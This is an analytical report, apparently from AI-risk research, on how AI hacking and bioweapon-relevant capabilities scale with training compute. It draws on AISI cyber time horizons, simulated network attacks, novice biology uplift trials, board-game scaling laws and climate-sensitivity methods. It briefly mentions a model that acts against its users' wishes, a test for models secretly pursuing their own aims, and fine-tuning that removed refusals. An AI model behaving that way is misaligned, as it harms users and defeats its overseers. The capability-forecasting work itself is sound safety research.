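The share of questions the models don't know the answer to falls at nearly the same rate as reducible loss did in the theory (30% for ten times the compute). That may be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on two rounded scores from one model family. The true gain per tenfold compute is lower if Meta trained the smallest model on less data, and higher if it distilled that model from a larger one.

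The format of the questions also affects how large an improvement from training looks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that one model scored 73% on questions with shortcuts to the answer, 43% on questions without them, and 36% in a format that doesn't show the answer options. OLMo 2, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 15 points higher on the questions without shortcuts but only 7 points higher in the format without options.

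The WMDP paper checked whether the benchmark's public questions were a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones. It compared two models' scores on the published set with their scores on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive, and the scores were about the same. With only two models, the check can't show whether scores on the two sets improve at the same rate as compute grows.

Increasing a model's size can improve its knowledge of some subjects more than others, even when the training data stay the same. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-language models, all trained on the same text in the same order. Accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz was 29 points higher for the model with 6 billion parameters than for the one with 160 million, but the gain varied considerably among the quiz's twelve topics. The gain in virology could likewise be larger or smaller than the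 average for biology.

One comparison suggests that hazardous knowledge still follows general capability fairly closely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI pre-trained after roughly halving several biology-related datasets. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability and no such reduction.

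Tasks that require many actions are less orderly. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested three sizes from each of the two families that Whitfill and colleagues had used for their elasticity. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, GAIA tests work with tools such as a web browser, and USACO consists of problems from a programming olympiad:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GAIA | USACO |
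|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 68% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 74% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 56% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 69% | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 71% | 25% | 10% |

Knowledge scores rise at every step, but Llama's GAIA score falls when the model becomes almost six times larger. Hacking resembles tool tasks like GAIA more than it resembles the knowledge test, so a slope from hazardous-knowledge questions is a poor guide to how hacking ability grows. Shanghai AI Lab also sorted 18 models, from 7 billion parameters up to the closed models of mid-2025, into broad risk zones. None crossed the early-warning line for hacking, so the zones are too coarse to show a slope.

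### Hacking tasks over time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software work in general. In the tasks described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the task length, in expert time, at which the model's success rate is 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that was 16 minutes.

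In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting acceleration.

The tasks had become too easy to settle the question. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

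These dates allow a rough comparison between hacking and general software work, even without compute figures. If the same models take both tests, effective compute grows equally for both, so it cancels out when we divide one growth rate by the other. AISI put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon over the same period at 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 months for hacking. The elasticity for hacking would then be 4.2/4.7, or about 0.9, times the elasticity for software. Multiplying the 0.454 from model families by this ratio gives about 0.41, so tenfold compute would multiply the hacking horizon by 2.5 instead of 2.8.

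AISI has revised its estimate of the doubling time, and the apparent close match depends on which estimate is used. With the eight-month doubling time, the same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.24 and a gain of only 1.7-fold. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest higher values. AISI and METR also tested slightly different models, and the calculation assumes that compute and better methods contribute in the same proportions to both skills.

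### A simulated network attack

Single hacking tasks don't test whether a model can combine many steps, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

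A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds three times and about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds six times. These intervals overlap, so the newer version might be no better at this attack. But it completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never finished.

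The jump from no completed attacks to three looks more sudden than the change in average steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing at every step and stops at its first failure:

| Chance of failing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

Each row has half the failure rate of the row before it. Opus 4.6's average is close to the 5% row, and Mythos Preview's is close to the 2.5% row. A model with a 19% chance of completing the attack would fail all ten attempts about one time in eight, so both models' results are compatible with this simple calculation. In reality, some steps are harder than others, and a model can get stuck at the same place in every run.

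If one halving separates the two models, that halving would take about 4.6 times the training compute at an elasticity of 0.454, or about 90 times in the theoretical chain. Either way, tracking the average number of steps would have shown the models approaching the end of the attack before Mythos Preview, when a count of completed attacks would have given no warning.

### Running time and elicitation

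Test scores can also rise without any change in training compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than most tests allow. They used AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, every model was still improving by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. In The Last Ones, three of the five models they examined were still improving at 100 million tokens.

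Other tests responded very differently:

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

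The gain on FrontierMath is particularly uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems. A model that gains little may not have reached its limit, since different tools might help it use the extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of large token budgets. A low token limit therefore hides more of new models' ability than of old models'. If the newer models also had more training compute, the measured gain per tenfold increase in compute will be too low. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes its results comparable over time, but it may also cause AISI to underestimate the trend in hacking ability.

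Allowing several attempts raised scores by 6 to 17 points across five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they didn't. In the hacking tests, models always learned when they had succeeded. That is often realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, but such feedback would be misleading in a test of a task where mistakes become visible only weeks later.

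Fine-tuning can also change scores, by very different amounts in different fields. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find the most it could do in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on compute. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The released model had scored zero on one set of biology questions only because it refused them, so a zero on such a test doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability.

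The extra training barely improved hacking ability. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model tested scored zero on the simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, that training on hacking didn't fix.

More sampling also helped little. Letting the model choose among several possible next actions raised its hacking scores by at most four points, and taking the most popular of many answers did not improve its biology scores. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Their training dataset was small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. But the contrast with the 2026 models suggests that extra running time helps only once a model can organise long tasks.

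General reasoning training had a much larger effect in Alibaba's models. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba made by training a Qwen 2.5 model to reason, scored 35% on USACO in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, compared with 7% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Increasing the ordinary model's size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its score by only six points. But QwQ did worse than the ordinary model on GAIA, scoring 8% compared with 13%, so any single multiplier for post-training would be wrong for at least one of these tests.

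### Software work and AI research

Tests of software engineering are the closest evidence we have on automated AI research that uses a consistent design. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same tools and token budgets to three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They counted a model as able to do a task if it solved the task in at least two separate attempts.

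Newer models could solve more tasks on every test, but the gains varied widely. The estimated effect of a newer generation was 0.25 on TerminalBench, which tests practical work at the command line, and only 0.04 on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to change real software projects. It was 0.49 on the hacking challenges, but those used a different set of models, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, if hacking ability rises faster than ordinary software skill, a slope from software tests would understate the danger.

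This series is a weak basis for predicting automated research. Programs check the answers to both software tests, and neither test requires a model to choose a worthwhile question or judge an ambiguous result. METR's finding that models designed no useful new tests of AI suggests that these skills matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into each successive release, so the series also can't be used to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

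The name of Shanghai AI Lab's "uncontrolled AI R&D" risk category can also mislead. The test in that category checks whether a model secretly pursues its own aims during development, and no model crossed the early-warning line. The test does not measure how well a model does research.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI models that score well on tests also help people do tasks comes from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems in eight areas relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

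AISI found an effect of similar size. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without a teacher, on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

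The main outcome was success at the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) achieved it, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages recorded.

Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with AI moderately reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. Success rates were far below what the researchers had planned for, so the trial was too small to narrow the range much further. If AI had doubled the odds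 of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences in the models' ability are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the results. On a logarithmic scale, the 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory is about a quarter of the 4.16-fold effect on written tasks. If that ratio held for future improvements, doubling the advantage on written tasks would multiply laboratory success by only 1.2. Nobody has tested whether it holds, and accuracy on questions is a different measure from success at a task.

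Several results suggest that the people using the models partly limited performance. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

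A larger model might fix those wrong answers but would help less with unsteady hands. It might also explain things better to a beginner, which would close the gap between written and practical results. Both studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't show how the benefit grows with training compute. A trial to measure that would give different groups models of different sizes. It would have to detect a smaller difference than the one between AI and no AI, which this trial already had too few people to detect. The results are also specific to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using theirs as a worst-case estimate.

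### From a test score to harm

A harmful project needs several things to go right, and a test usually covers only some of them. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials and let them do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the parts work together.

Suppose a project has four stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, giving the whole project a 6% chance. An AI model that makes success at one stage certain only doubles the overall chance, to 12.5%. A model that raises every stage to 70% nearly quadruples it, to 24%, although its effect on each stage is smaller. So the gain in harm can be smaller or larger than the gain on any one test, depending on the other obstacles the attacker faces.

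Real stages are rarely independent. If the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory trial had applied independently to each of the three core tasks, the chance of completing all three would have risen nearly threefold. Hong and colleagues estimated a rise of only 1.3-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One reason may be that people who succeeded at one task would often have succeeded at the others anyway.

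The harm per success can change too. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes acts against its users' wishes. If it does so half as often as the year before, but each incident causes three times the damage, expected harm has risen by 50% even though the model's test score has improved.

The biggest difference between hacking tests and real attacks is that the tests lack an opponent. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

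Even modest defences could change how much attack success rises with training compute. If each step of a 32-step attack carried a 5% chance that someone noticed and stopped it, a model that never made a mistake would still finish only 19% of the time. A model that improved from 67% to 100% on the undefended network would improve only from 13% to 19% on the defended one. More training compute would raise success above 19% only if it made the model harder to detect.

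## Comparisons with board games, other computing fields and brains

Board games have an opponent, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. A researcher can also train hundreds of small game-playing programs on a modest budget, so controlled experiments exist for some games. Chess programs and weather forecasts have run on ever faster computers for more than half a century, so both have long records. It is much less clear how far results about chess apply to hacking.

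### Long records in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected figures on computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line of performance against the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Data points | Change with tenfold computing power | Variation explained |
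|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

A chess program that gains 242 Elo points from ten times the computing power should score about 80% against the earlier program, counting a draw as half a win. The same gain raises its score much less against a weak opponent. Stockfish, the best program in mid-2021, was rated 665 points above the highest-rated human ever, so it should already score about 98% against that player. Another 242 points would raise this to 99.5%.

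Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady progress in these fields takes exponentially more computing power. When they also took the logarithm of performance, they got an exponent of only 0.05 for chess and for Go. The returns look tiny because an Elo rating is already a logarithm of playing strength, the quantity that sets the odds of winning. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute means that playing strength grows as a power of compute. For chess that power is 242/400, or about 0.6. The 0.05 also depends on where the Elo scale puts its zero, since adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent but not the odds of any game.

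Most of this computing power went into running the programs. For chess, Thompson and colleagues measured it in positions searched per second during play. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten options, looking four moves ahead would take 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead would take a million, so each extra move would require ten times the computing power. Searching further ahead is closer to letting a language model think for longer than to training a larger one. For Go, they also used the speed of the machine, and for weather, they used the capacity of the forecasting agency's supercomputers.

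The lines also combine the effects of more computing power and better methods, as trends in language models do. A modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with vastly more hardware. Better algorithms must therefore have contributed a great deal, yet in the regression everything except computing power accounts for only 12% of the variation. Much of the algorithms' contribution therefore appears in the fitted line as an effect of hardware.

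Thompson and colleagues checked for this by comparing changes between successive data points instead of levels. The chess gain fell from 242 Elo points to a statistically insignificant 93 (standard error 55). The Go gain fell only to 209, and the three-day forecast gain to 0.21°F. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect was no longer significant. They note that this test is demanding, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. They also argue that engineers' experiments show that computing power causes the gains. For example, a weather agency can let a one-hour forecast run for two hours and see how much it improves. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that the historical slope is the right size.

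Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from a machine ten times faster, which suggests that the chess figure is roughly right for a program whose method stays fixed. The protein folding figure has less support. The main estimate has only five data points, and the compute for one of them, AlphaFold 1, is a guess scaled up from another program. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues use results from Rosetta@home, a project that ran the same method with more computing power. Their table shows gains of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, but the accompanying text gives 3% to 8%. If the table is right, the gain with a fixed method is around a tenth of the historical one.

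I would exclude the oil figure. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, and at 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase, its success rate should have risen by 228 points, which is impossible. The estimate avoids this only by assuming that drilling gets harder, lowering the success rate at fixed computing power by 14 points every year. Thompson and colleagues also planned to study four companies but dropped three because their data were sparse or implausible.

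### Board games with training compute under control

AlphaZero trains a neural network to play a game by having it play against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve its choices. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The models differed in depth, width and length of training. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other.

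At each level of training compute, Jones took the best rating any run had reached. Between random and perfect play, this best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a model has an expected score of 95% against one with a tenth of its compute. A model with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the result is the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, though the resemblance may be a coincidence.

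The gain appears only in the middle of the compute range, because below some amount of compute a model plays no better than chance, and once its play is perfect it cannot improve. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for any improvement by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A series of small runs on a large board could therefore show no gain even when slightly larger runs would show a steep one. But results from small boards predicted the frontier on larger ones well, so in Hex at least, an easier version of the problem was useful for forecasting a harder one.

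Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with two other games. They rated 1,326 AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago, and trained each configuration six times to average out luck. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponents matched even though a Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from and a Pentago player has up to 288.

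It doesn't extend to Hex, where Neumann and Gros work out an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data. They don't know why, but the games differ, and Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also kept most of the software's default settings and warn that tuning could change their exponents, as it did for language models.

The trend broke down in two other games, Checkers and Oware. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that agents improved with network size up to a point and then abruptly got worse. Perfect play wasn't the limit, since Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Both games tend to finish in a fairly small set of positions, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks got better at those positions and worse at the early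 ones, which matter more. The experiments varied network size rather than total compute, and a developer who noticed the problem could change the settings. Still, someone who had studied only Connect Four and Pentago would not have predicted the decline.

### From Elo points to time horizon

We can roughly compare these results with those for language models by treating each task as an opponent. METR found that a model's 50% time horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. A model has even odds of success on tasks at its 50% horizon and four-to-one odds on tasks about a fifth as long, so a fivefold change in task length corresponds to a fourfold change in odds, or 241 Elo points.

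| Evidence | Elo gain with tenfold compute | Equivalent growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, changes between data points | 93 | 1.9× |
| Language-model families (elasticity 0.454) | 156 | 2.8× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 4.4× |
| Chess, historical trend | 242 | 5.0× |
| Go, historical trend | 246 | 5.2× |
| Hex | 500 | 28× |

Apart from Hex, the games fall roughly within the range from model families. That is mildly encouraging, but the conversion is loose because task length and playing strength are different measures, and the three chess and Go rows in the table are based on computing speed during play rather than training compute.

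The controlled studies also help convert gains from running compute into gains from training compute. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 20 times the running compute had the same effect as about three times the training compute. The historical chess gain of 242 points for tenfold running compute would become about 285 points for tenfold training compute at the Hex ratio, and roughly 600 at the Claude ratio.

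### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained without human games, gives a much larger number. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 after 40 days, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the returns to compute from the training curve of a shorter run. Between hours 15 and 40, the rating rose from about 2,400, near the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. He puts this gain at 1.9 standard deviations among Go players. Compute grew a little under threefold over the same period, so a tenfold increase would give about four standard deviations. Allowing for problems with this method, he settles on two to four standard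 deviations per tenfold increase.

In Elo terms, the same stretch of the curve implies a gain of about 3,800 points for tenfold compute, more than seven times the Hex figure and 17 times the Connect Four figure. The most likely explanation is that it measures how fast a particular network learns once it has started to improve. Jones found that the rating of any single run follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. To estimate the gain from a tenfold larger compute budget, a developer needs the best rating reached at each level of compute across many runs, each with a network of suitable size.

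Greenblatt acknowledges this difficulty. He notes that the final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seemed to need more compute to reach the same ratings, and that progress through the human range was slower in practice than a rate of four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute would predict. Neumann and Gros add that if their results carry over to Go, DeepMind's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. The long flat end of the training curve is consistent with the networks being too small.

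His figures also allow a different estimate. If 1,600 Elo points span 1.9 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 840 points. The 220 to 500 points that the controlled studies found for tenfold compute would then equal only 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. This estimate applies slopes from other games to Go, so it isn't a direct measurement. It is lower than the gain of about one standard deviation that Greenblatt found for language models on exams. All of these ratings include search during play. He thinks the gain from AlphaGo Zero's training might also be closer to one standard deviation without search.

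### Brain size and intelligence

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average, and Greenblatt uses this to estimate what a larger network might gain. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 12%. Twenty successive increases of 12% multiply volume by roughly ten, so a brain ten times the average size would be about 20 standard deviations above average. If each of these adds 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, the total gain is six standard deviations of IQ.

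This comparison treats brain volume as if it were training compute. When developers make a language model ten times larger, they normally also train it on ten times more data, so compute grows a hundredfold. If compute grows as the square of size, ten times the compute corresponds to an increase of only about ten standard deviations in brain volume and three in IQ.

Greenblatt gives no margin of error for the 0.3, and it's a correlation, which needn't equal the effect of making a brain larger. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers test scores in other ways. Harmful mutations may do both as well. Comparing siblings is one way to reduce such problems, because brothers and sisters share parents and usually a home. If the sibling with the larger brain had a smaller advantage than the 0.3 implies, the sum should use the smaller number. Even this isn't a clean experiment, since siblings differ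 in many of their genes, and errors in measuring either sibling blur the difference between them. (Noisy IQ tests also weaken the correlation in the general population, so the 0.3 could be too low.)

The table shows how much depends on this input. The lower values are illustrations:

| IQ gain per standard deviation of brain volume | Gain with tenfold compute, if compute grows with volume | Gain if compute grows with the square of volume |
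|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |

If other causes accounted for two-thirds of the correlation, the brain comparison would give one or two standard deviations, close to the exam results. That alone could resolve the apparent conflict between the evidence from brains and from language models.

Extrapolating from 12% to tenfold is harder to defend. People two standard deviations above the average in volume have brains about 1.6 times as large as people two below it. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is five times as large as that range. The calculation also assumes that every further 12% helps as much as the last. If IQ instead rose by the same amount for every extra cubic centimetre, a tenfold larger brain would be 75 standard deviations above average in volume and more than 22 above average in IQ. If the benefit shrank as brains grew,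 the gain could be far below six standard deviations. All three relationships would look almost the same across the range of human brain sizes.

Greenblatt notes that larger brains may have more connections per neuron, so a 12% larger brain would use more than 12% more compute. Taking a value halfway between proportional and squared growth, he gets five standard deviations, although his inputs give about four. A brain ten times larger also uses ten times the compute whenever it thinks, while a language model trained with ten times the compute needs only about three times as much to run. In the other direction, a person with a larger brain doesn't get more years of experience to learn from. He gives the comparison little weight, but it raises his best guess somewhat.

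Even a correct answer would be in units of IQ. Hacking ability depends on much more than IQ, so one standard deviation of IQ would probably correspond to less than one standard deviation of hacking ability.

Comparisons between species add little. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', but people also have language and knowledge passed down over generations, so the comparison is like one between two models whose developers used different data and methods. Even the difference in compute is uncertain, because chimpanzees seem to have fewer connections per neuron in the neocortex. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since elephants have larger brains than people.

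### When an analogy should count

An analogy can help estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute if the added compute went into training, the method stayed the same, and the results can be converted to the scale used for the dangerous capability. The measurements should also cover a comparable increase in compute, with scores well away from the scale's minimum and maximum. Connect Four and Pentago meet these conditions fairly well. The chess record fails the first two, AlphaGo Zero's curve shows progress within one training run rather than results from runs of different sizes, and the brain comparison fails nearly all of them.

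The slope must also carry over from one field to another. Using Connect Four's slope to predict Hex's would have given an answer wrong by a factor of 2.3, even with the same basic algorithm and the same kind of task. Hacking by a language model is surely further from Connect Four than Hex is, so any slope borrowed from a board game should have an error of at least about a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This factor is better read as one standard error than as an outer limit.

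Applying that error to Connect Four's 220 points gives a range of about 96 to 506 points. Tenfold compute would then multiply the time horizon by 1.9 to 29. This is some evidence against the 1.4-fold gain in the simplest theory, but the range is too wide to distinguish between the estimates from different model families.

Every failed condition should widen the range further, and the evidence above gives a rough idea of how much:

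| Problem | Evidence | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Different field | Connect Four compared with Hex | 2.3 |
| Methods changed along with compute | Chess gain of 242 points compared with 93 | 2.6 |
| Compute went into running, not training | Exchange rates for Hex and Claude | About 2 |

If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. For the chess record, this gives a factor of about 4.2. The estimate of 242 points, which had a standard error of only 16, widens to a range of roughly 57 to 1,030 points. Converted to time horizon, that range runs from 1.5-fold to nearly a thousandfold, so the chess record adds almost nothing to an overall estimate.

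Each of these factors comes from only one or two comparisons, and protein folding suggests that changes in method can matter far more than they did in chess. When the direction of an error is known, correcting the estimate is also better than only widening its range. Changing methods usually makes the gain from compute look too large, while counting the compute used to run a system as training compute probably makes it look too small. The chess estimate contains both errors, and nobody has shown that they cancel. No amount of widening is enough for AlphaGo Zero, because the steep part of a single training run doesn't show how much a larger training budget improves the best network. The useful correction would be to train Go networks of several sizes on several compute budgets and compare the best network at each budget.

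## Combining the lines of evidence into one range

Training with ten times the compute multiplies a model's time horizon by about 1.4 in the simplest theory, by 2.8 to 5.5 in the model families, and by 4.4 if results from Connect Four and Pentago carry over. Combining these estimates into one range requires deciding how much to trust each one and how much of their agreement comes from shared data.

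Climate scientists face the same kind of problem when they estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They can't run that experiment on the planet, so they rely on cloud physics, the warming since industrialisation and traces of ancient climates, none of which settles the answer alone. In 1979, a committee of the US National Research Council put the sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, without saying how likely the true value was to lie in that range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013, but with a probability of at least 66%. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), the most developed precedent for setting a range from mixed evidence, narrowed the 66% range to 2.6–3.9 °C.

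### One definition for every line

Earlier researchers had often used different or vague definitions of climate sensitivity, which made some of their estimates seem to conflict when they didn't. Sherwood and colleagues therefore began by choosing one quantity, S, which is the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They define it by taking the climate's behaviour over the 150 years after a hypothetical sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and extending it to the point where the planet would stop gaining heat.

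S differs slightly from the final warming after thousands of years. In long climate-model runs, the final warming for one doubling of CO2 averaged 6% more than S, and the team put an error of ±20% on that ratio. Ancient climates had thousands of years to settle, so evidence from them must be converted to S using this ratio, which adds the ratio's error to the estimate.

For compute, a comparable definition would be the elasticity of METR's 50% time horizon with respect to total training compute, with the recipe fixed, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Results in Elo points or standard deviations would then also need to be converted to task length. The last section's conversion from Elo points was rough, so its error could easily be larger than the original measurement error.

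### From evidence to likelihoods

Sherwood and colleagues next assessed three lines of evidence separately. The process evidence concerns feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, water vapour and ice that amplify or damp warming. They estimated six feedbacks and added them to get a total, λ. The sensitivity is then

S = −F/λ

F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4.0 watts per square metre. The process evidence gives a λ of −1.30 (standard error 0.44), and so an S of 3.1 K. Moving λ by one standard error either way gives 2.3 K and 4.7 K. The upper value is twice as far from 3.1 K as the lower one because λ is in the denominator, which is one reason high sensitivities are hard to exclude.

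The historical evidence comes from comparing recent warming with the heating that caused it. This is difficult because airborne particles from pollution have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. The ancient evidence comes mainly from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago.

For each line of evidence, the team calculated a likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of S fits that evidence, and scaled it so that the best-fitting value scores 1. An S of 1 K scores about 0.1 on the ice-age evidence and 0.2 on the warm-period evidence. If the errors in the two are independent, the scores can be multiplied, which gives 0.02. An S of 6 K scores about 0.35 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.14. Neither period's evidence rules out 1 K by itself, but together they count heavily against it, and less heavily against 6 K.

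### What an extreme value would require

In 2016, Stevens and colleagues proposed that scientists spell out everything that would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very low or very high. They called these accounts "storylines". *Assembling the climate story*, a review of such methods, describes the approach as reasoning by refutation, because scientists can discard the values that depend on a storyline if it conflicts with the evidence.

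Sherwood and colleagues found that an S of 1.5 K or less would require three surprises: clouds that counteract warming, contrary to satellite observations; pollution that has barely cooled the planet; and temperatures in both ancient periods that changed less than the reconstructions suggest. An S above 4.5 K is also unlikely, but it conflicts less with the evidence. It would require clouds to amplify warming more than studies indicate, pollution to have hidden a lot of warming, and dust and ice sheets to have cooled the ice-age world much less than expected. For several of these conditions, the team also lists an alternative that would have the same effect.

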